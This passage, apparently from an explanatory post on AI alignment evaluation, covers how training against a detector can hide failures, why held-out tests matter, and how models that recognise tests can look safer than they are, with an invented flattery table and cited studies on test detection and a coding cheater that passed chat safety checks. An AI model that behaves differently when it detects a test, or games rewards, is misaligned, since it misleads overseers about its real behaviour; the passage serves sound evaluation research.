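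Training attempts are rarely independent. A commenter on the post notes that the available methods might mostly work or mostly fail together. Suppose a flawed reward model makes every run drift. A team that retries until a detector with 80% sensitivity flags nothing will need five attempts on average and will always end up with a drifted model. The number of failed attempts is therefore evidence, and a team should record it alongside the clean result.

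Training on a detector can still improve a model. Beigi and colleagues' auditor reduced sycophancy when they used it to adjust the reward. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the forum post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held in reserve, and that a team's ability to measure alignment depends on what it leaves out of training.

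In a variation on the example, suppose training against the detector corrects four of the eight detectable failures and hides the other four. The number of checkpoints that drift falls from 10 in 100 to 6, but the detector catches none of those 6, and about 7% of the checkpoints that pass have drifted. Without this training, only 2.4% of those that pass would have drifted, so a team that releases only checkpoints that pass would have done better to keep the detector out of training.

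A team should keep some tests out of both training and model selection. Selection includes choosing a checkpoint, learning rate or data filter by its effect on the test result. A reserved test gives the most reliable evidence when the team runs it once, on the final candidate. If the candidate fails and the team uses the result to repair it, that test has become part of selection and the team needs a new one.

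The reserved test should also be of a different kind from those used in training. A fresh batch of sycophancy prompts in the same format may share the old batch's weaknesses. To find out how far such weaknesses extend to other detectors, a team can train models with known faults against one detector and measure how many more faults the others miss afterwards.

When detection remains weak, a team can compensate by optimising less. At 20% sensitivity, the share of all checkpoints that drift would have to fall from 10% to about 2.7% to keep drift among passed checkpoints at 2.4%. Stopping earlier or using a stronger KL penalty might achieve this, but would give up some real improvement.

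### Models that recognise a test

Keeping a test out of training doesn't help if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as another identifiability problem. Two policies may behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere, so those tests can't distinguish them. The paper presents this limit as dependent on stated assumptions, including that the policy can respond to signs of a test, and not as proof that verification is always impossible.

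Recent models can often recognise tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which transcripts in a mixed set came from evaluations and which came from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial model families the newest version did best. The real conversations came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. The experiment doesn't show whether models notice tests without being asked, or whether they act differently when they do.

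Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Kaplan's questions were rated 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests, but the most test-like of the 30 questions about self-interest showed no more and no less drift than the others.

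If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, testing can rank two versions of the model in the wrong order. In this invented example, both versions flatter users in only 5% of the tests they recognise and behave as usual in the rest.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in real use | 15% | 30% |
| Tests recognised | 20% | 80% |
| Flattery measured in tests | 13% | 10% |

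Flattery has doubled in real use, but the new version looks better in the tests.

The best way to check whether a clean test result holds in real use is to measure behaviour there, by grading sampled conversations or asking outside readers to judge responses from both sides of an A/B test. Before release, a team can place its test questions inside realistic conversations and check whether the answers change. A developer can also try adjusting the model's activations so that it behaves during tests as it does with real users. Kaplan describes an experiment in which researchers did this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test.

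A model can also pass tests it doesn't recognise as tests, because they resemble its training. In another study Kaplan reviews, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks received further safety training on chat prompts. It then did well on chat evaluations but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. A team whose assistant uses tools therefore has to test it on tasks that require tools.
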